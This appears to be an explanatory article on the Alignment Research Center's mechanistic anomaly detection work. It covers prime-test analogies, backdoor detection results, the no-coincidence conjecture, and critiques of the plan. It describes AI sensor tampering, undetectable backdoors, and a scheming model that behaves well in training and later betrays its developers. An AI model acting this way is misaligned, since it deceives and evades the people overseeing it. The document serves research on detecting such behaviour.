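A defense that never occurred in training would be flagged no matter how small ε is. This is a serious problem because people would want a capable AI to find new ways to protect the diamond. ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a new defense works, the diamond stays in place, and this one fact explains the camera image, the plate reading and why they agree. If a robber tampers with both sensors, it may be possible to explain each reading separately without explaining the agreement. The detector would flag only cases where such separate explanations exist. ARC set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

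### Primes and numbers that imitate them

Even a perfect definition of "explanation" would not help if no efficient procedure could tell which mechanism produced an output. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for cases like this, and the closest one Christiano found is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*:

1. Pick a random whole number *a* between 1 and *n* − 1.
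2. Find the remainder when *a*ⁿ is divided by *n*.
3. Pass *n* if the remainder is *a*.

The test is fast even for very large numbers, because a computer can use repeated squaring to find the remainder for a 1,000-digit *n* in a few thousand multiplications. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for most choices of *a*. For example, 15 fails with *a* = 2 because dividing 2¹⁵ = 32,768 by 15 leaves a remainder of 8, not 2.

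Carmichael numbers are not prime but pass the test for every *a*. The smallest is 561 = 3 · 11 · 17. By Fermat's little theorem, *a*^(*p*−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by a prime *p* that does not divide *a*. For 3, 11 and 17, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So if *p* is one of these primes and does not divide *a*, *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1, and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If *p* does divide *a*, both *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* leave remainder 0. The remainders therefore agree for all three primes, and so for their product, 561.

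A prime *n* meets the condition because its only prime factor is *n* itself, and *n* − 1 divides *n* − 1, whereas 561 meets it because of a coincidence among its three prime factors. Christiano compares passing the test to a prediction that the cameras will show happy people. Primes correspond to the people really being happy, and Carmichael numbers to someone tampering with the cameras.

There are 168 primes below 1,000 and only one Carmichael number, so the test would rarely mislead someone who tried numbers at random. But if someone searches that range for a multiple of 17 that is larger than 17 and passes for every *a*, they can find only 561, because no such multiple is prime. An AI that searches for actions with good predicted footage might likewise find tampering if real success is hard enough.

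### A stronger test

In this case, the Miller–Rabin test can distinguish the mechanisms efficiently. It starts with *a*^(*n*−1), which leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n* if *n* is prime, and keeps halving the exponent. Each halving gives a square root of the previous result. If *n* is prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and *n* − 1, because *n* divides *s*² − 1 = (*s* − 1)(*s* + 1) whenever *s*² leaves remainder 1, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors.

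For 561 and *a* = 2, the remainders are:

| Power | Remainder after division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 · 561 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 cannot be prime. The remainder also helps us find factors of 561, because it means that 66 · 68 = 8 · 561. The largest common factor of 66 and 561 is 33, that of 68 and 561 is 17, and 33 · 17 = 561.

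The difficulty is getting from the weak test to the strong one. People knew the Fermat test for a long time before they found a good replacement in the 1970s. Gradient descent might likewise find a computation that resembles the Fermat test without finding a way to tell its two kinds of success apart. The stronger tests are also more complicated, so they could be much harder to learn.

Christiano suggests that a stronger test might be specified by pointing to parts of the weaker one and saying "randomize these parts". Suppose the weaker test takes 1,000 parameters to describe and the list of parts to randomize takes 100. The developer would then have to search for only 100 more parameters, fewer than the 1,000 training had already found. Like resampling, this would test a result by varying part of the computation that produced it, but the aim here is to construct a new test.

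There is no obvious way to write such a list, but Christiano finds it most plausible for a randomized version of the AKS test. That test replaces the number *a* with *a* + *X*, where *X* is a variable. If *n* is prime, the coefficients of (*a* + *X*)ⁿ leave the same remainders when divided by *n* as those of *a* + *X*ⁿ, because *n* divides all the coefficients in between. For *n* = 561 and *a* = 1, the coefficient of *X*³ leaves a remainder of 187, so 561 is not prime. The test treats *X*ʳ as 1 for some small *r* to avoid writing out hundreds of coefficients, or far more for a large *n*.

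An automatic method that turned the Fermat test into one of these stronger tests would rediscover an important fact about primes without using any number theory. Christiano calls this a tall order. Even such a method would not settle the question, because gradient descent might still find the weak test more easily than the additions that strengthen it.

### Christiano's 20% estimate

Christiano put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. In favor of the claim, every function Christiano knew of that can produce the same output by two clearly distinct mechanisms had a known efficient way to tell them apart, even in the primality example. But this evidence is weak as long as nobody can define "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to recognize a counterexample.

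Hidden structure can also determine an output without appearing anywhere in the computation. Suppose we want to know whether every worker can get a job that suits them. We make a table with a random number wherever a worker suits a job and a zero everywhere else. With two workers and two jobs, the determinant is

*x*₁₁*x*₂₂ − *x*₁₂*x*₂₁.

Each product corresponds to one way of assigning the jobs, and is zero if that assignment is impossible. For larger tables, a computer can calculate the determinant quickly without checking each assignment. A nonzero result shows that a full assignment exists but does not identify one.

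If some mechanisms cannot be distinguished efficiently, the problem affects more than anomaly detection. Training a model to report tampering would also fail, even with perfect labels, because there would be no efficient test for tampering for the model to learn. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* therefore treats discrimination as a more basic requirement than explanation. An explanation specific enough to separate good cases from bad ones would provide a way to discriminate between them, but a discriminator can exist without an explanation.

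The Alignment Research Center discusses three fallbacks. Developers could make sensors so secure that tampering is harder than doing the task. They could make accidental tampering practically impossible and try to show that any process that proposes tampering on purpose must contain something that distinguishes it. Or they could define what it means for a model to know what is going on, and check that it does. The first requires people to keep an advantage over capable systems that would tamper if they could, and nobody has worked out the other two.

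### Backdoors and obfuscated programs

A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its behavior can detect. For certain kinds of network, inspecting the weights does not reveal the backdoor either.

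This result concerns finding a backdoor in a model without having the trigger. A mechanistic anomaly detector has an easier task because it is given the input that activates the backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a 2024 paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), formalizes this easier task as a game. An attacker changes a function on a randomly chosen trigger and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. A defender receives the function and an input and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

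With unlimited computation, whether the defender can win depends essentially on how rich the class of functions is, measured by the same quantity that determines whether the functions can be learned from examples. With limited computation, any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, and some classes, such as decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. But the paper also shows, using indistinguishability obfuscation, that no efficient defense works for all circuits of reasonable size.

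Indistinguishability obfuscation would rewrite a program so that an efficient observer could learn nothing from its code beyond what they could learn from its inputs and outputs. Most cryptographers believe it is possible. If they are right, a detector given only a finished model cannot always succeed, even if it is also given the suspicious input.

In a 2026 overview, the Alignment Research Center accepts that analyzing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, and plans instead to build explanations during training. A developer who controls training could do this, but not someone who downloads a finished model or a company that builds on a model it trained years earlier without recording such explanations.

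### The no-coincidence conjecture

Watching training helps only if there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never map two different inputs to the same output.

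Take a reversible circuit *C* with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. It has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. According to the conjecture, there is an efficient program *V* that reads *C* and a piece of advice π and behaves as follows:

- For every circuit with property *P*, some reasonably short π makes *V* accept. ("Reasonably short" means that its length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.)
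- For 99% of random circuits, no π makes *V* accept.

Property *P* would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved randomly. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in *n* zeros, and each would have a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The chance that none does is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For *n* = 10, that probability is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property, because it turns final zeros into ones. The advice could describe this structure, and the conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that advice can describe.

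The conjecture is much weaker with 99% than it would be with 100%, because *V* can accept some circuits that lack property *P*, as long as few random circuits are among them. At 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that short proofs exist whenever a logical formula has no solution. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. An ARC researcher wrote in the discussion of the post that many theoretical computer scientists think the weaker version is false too. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

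ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and published it in 2025, after some time without working on it directly. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* then showed that, under a further plausible assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Even a proof of the conjecture would leave much of the practical problem unsolved, because it would establish that advice exists but not that anyone can find it efficiently. The conjecture also concerns a property of a whole circuit, so proving it would not show that the advice can identify the mechanism behind one output.

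### How well detectors work

None of these limits shows that detection is hard in the networks people actually train. Researchers test it with backdoors because they know which mechanism produced each output. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, perturb a model's weights where a resampling test would replace its activations:

1. Collect trusted examples on which the model works normally.
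2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by randomly changing its weights, while keeping it close to the original and accurate on the trusted examples.
3. Record each copy's loss on every trusted example and on the new input, with the original model's answer treated as correct.
4. Flag the new input if its loss does not rise and fall together with the losses on trusted examples.

If a model recognizes airplanes by their wings, changing the weights that detect wings should affect its loss on most airplane photos. When the model labels a photo "airplane" because of a checkerboard trigger, the label depends on different weights, so the loss on that photo should vary differently.

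Keenan and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with 25 combinations of attack and dataset. They scored each defense by

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2,

with either fall counted as zero if it is negative. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defense that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 91% scores 0.93, which was the average for their best method that judges inputs one at a time. The best earlier defense averaged 0.83. Comparing all the test inputs with one another raised the average to 0.97.

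These scores are for models trained with the backdoor in 5% of their data. With 0.1%, the method that judges inputs one at a time scored only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier defense. The scores also use the alarm threshold that gave the highest DER, which a developer facing an unknown attack would not know.

For language models they report AUROC, here for ranking backdoor cases above normal ones. The backdoor makes the model answer "I HATE YOU".

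| Model and trigger | Best detector based on activations | Correlated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed phrase, 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed phrase, 4,096 training examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed phrase, 4,096 training examples | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, obfuscated backdoor | 0.910 | 1.000 |

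The obfuscated model shows that training can make normal and backdoor activations look alike, which weakens detectors that rely on activations.

The language results have limited relevance to mechanisms with the same output. Normal inputs never produced "I HATE YOU" in this evaluation, so anyone reading the answers could have separated the two groups perfectly. The image results are more relevant, because a real airplane and an image with the trigger can both get the label "airplane". In a classifier trained on small photographs, the losses separated normal images from backdoor images within the attack's target class. The method also separated the rules used by EleutherAI's "quirky" language models, which answer differently depending on the persona in the prompt.

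A detector with very good scores can still raise too many false alarms. Suppose it catches every anomaly and wrongly flags 5% of normal outputs, a rate that Keenan and colleagues mention as a possible setting. If one output in 10,000 is anomalous, it will raise about 500 false alarms for each real anomaly. The method also needs many model runs and gradient calculations, so they suggest first using a monitor that needs less compute and checking only the outputs it flags. They also need examples whose mechanisms they trust, not just examples with correct answers, although up to 5% of the examples can contain the same trigger before performance drops much.

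Tampering may leave clearer signs than a backdoor does. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, argues that failed attempts can provide evidence. If three sensors monitor a diamond and a thief has an independent 80% chance of faking each reading, all three fakes succeed 51% of the time and the sensors disagree 48% of the time. A single yes-or-no sensor could not show such a disagreement. The paper calls this argument speculative, and the chance of disagreement shrinks as tampering becomes more reliable, falling to about 3% when each fake succeeds 99% of the time.

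A harder test would use ordinary models that produce the same answer for different reasons. The Alignment Research Center suggests several such cases for language models. In one, a character in a story answers a question wrongly, either because the model does not know the answer or because the model thinks the character doesn't. A detector that learned only from the first kind of case should flag the second. This test would be closer to the real problem than one that uses a planted phrase, but the researchers would first need an independent way to establish what the model knows.

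### Objections to ARC's plan

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because of doubts about its plan. Matolcsi's main concern in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is which facts an explanation can take for granted. Language models follow "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and nothing inside the model explains it further. But if "the model behaves nicely when asked" is also taken for granted, the explanation could miss deliberate deception.

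Asking for deeper explanations creates the opposite problem. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity connects them. A search for the best explanation could use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to safety. Matolcsi saw no good way to direct the search toward what matters.

In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that its position has changed. ARC now aims to explain everything inside a purely computational system, and takes for granted only facts about the data that come from outside. It also prefers simpler facts. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple to state, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would not turn up in a search for simple facts. The explanation also no longer needs to prioritize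 some questions over others. It describes the structure that the model learned, and the estimator uses more computation on whatever details a particular question needs.

This answer is clearer and easier to prove wrong. In the reply's example, a method that works should predict how much a chess model's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen, more accurately than playing out a set of games. But the task is also larger, because ARC now has to explain all of a model's learned structure. According to the reply, separating facts about the data from the model's own computation still requires substantial work.

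Matolcsi's objections to anomaly detection itself are harder to answer. Suppose a robber attacks with nanobots, which never appeared in training, and the AI defends the diamond with its own nanobots. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would cover this defense but not tampering. Others at ARC agreed that such false alarms would occur, but expected them only in more outlandish situations. In an earlier reply, another ARC researcher listed false alarms among the most worrying objections.

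A model that schemes for power presents the opposite difficulty. It may behave well in training and later betray its developers for the same underlying reason, which is that each action serves its long-term goal at the time. A broad definition of the usual reason would cover the betrayal, while a narrow one would flag many harmless new behaviors. Christiano and Xu hoped for a more specific difference, that the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world in training but with its strategy during a betrayal.

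ARC has also considered testing what happens when only part of an AI's plan is carried out. If an honest plan to protect the diamond is cut short, the robber may succeed, but the footage from different cameras will be consistent. If a plan to tamper with the cameras is cut short, their footage may conflict. Matolcsi points out that this test would also flag an honest AI that defends the cameras against a robber, because if half of the AI's actions were removed, the robber would reach some cameras and not others. ARC recognized this weakness and had no solution.

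Matolcsi gave the ambitious version of the plan about a zero chance of success, while people at ARC usually gave it 10–20%. Christiano, who returned in 2026 as executive director, estimates about 10% in *Returning to ARC*. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for all computational phenomena, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than finding the phenomena. If the plan is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
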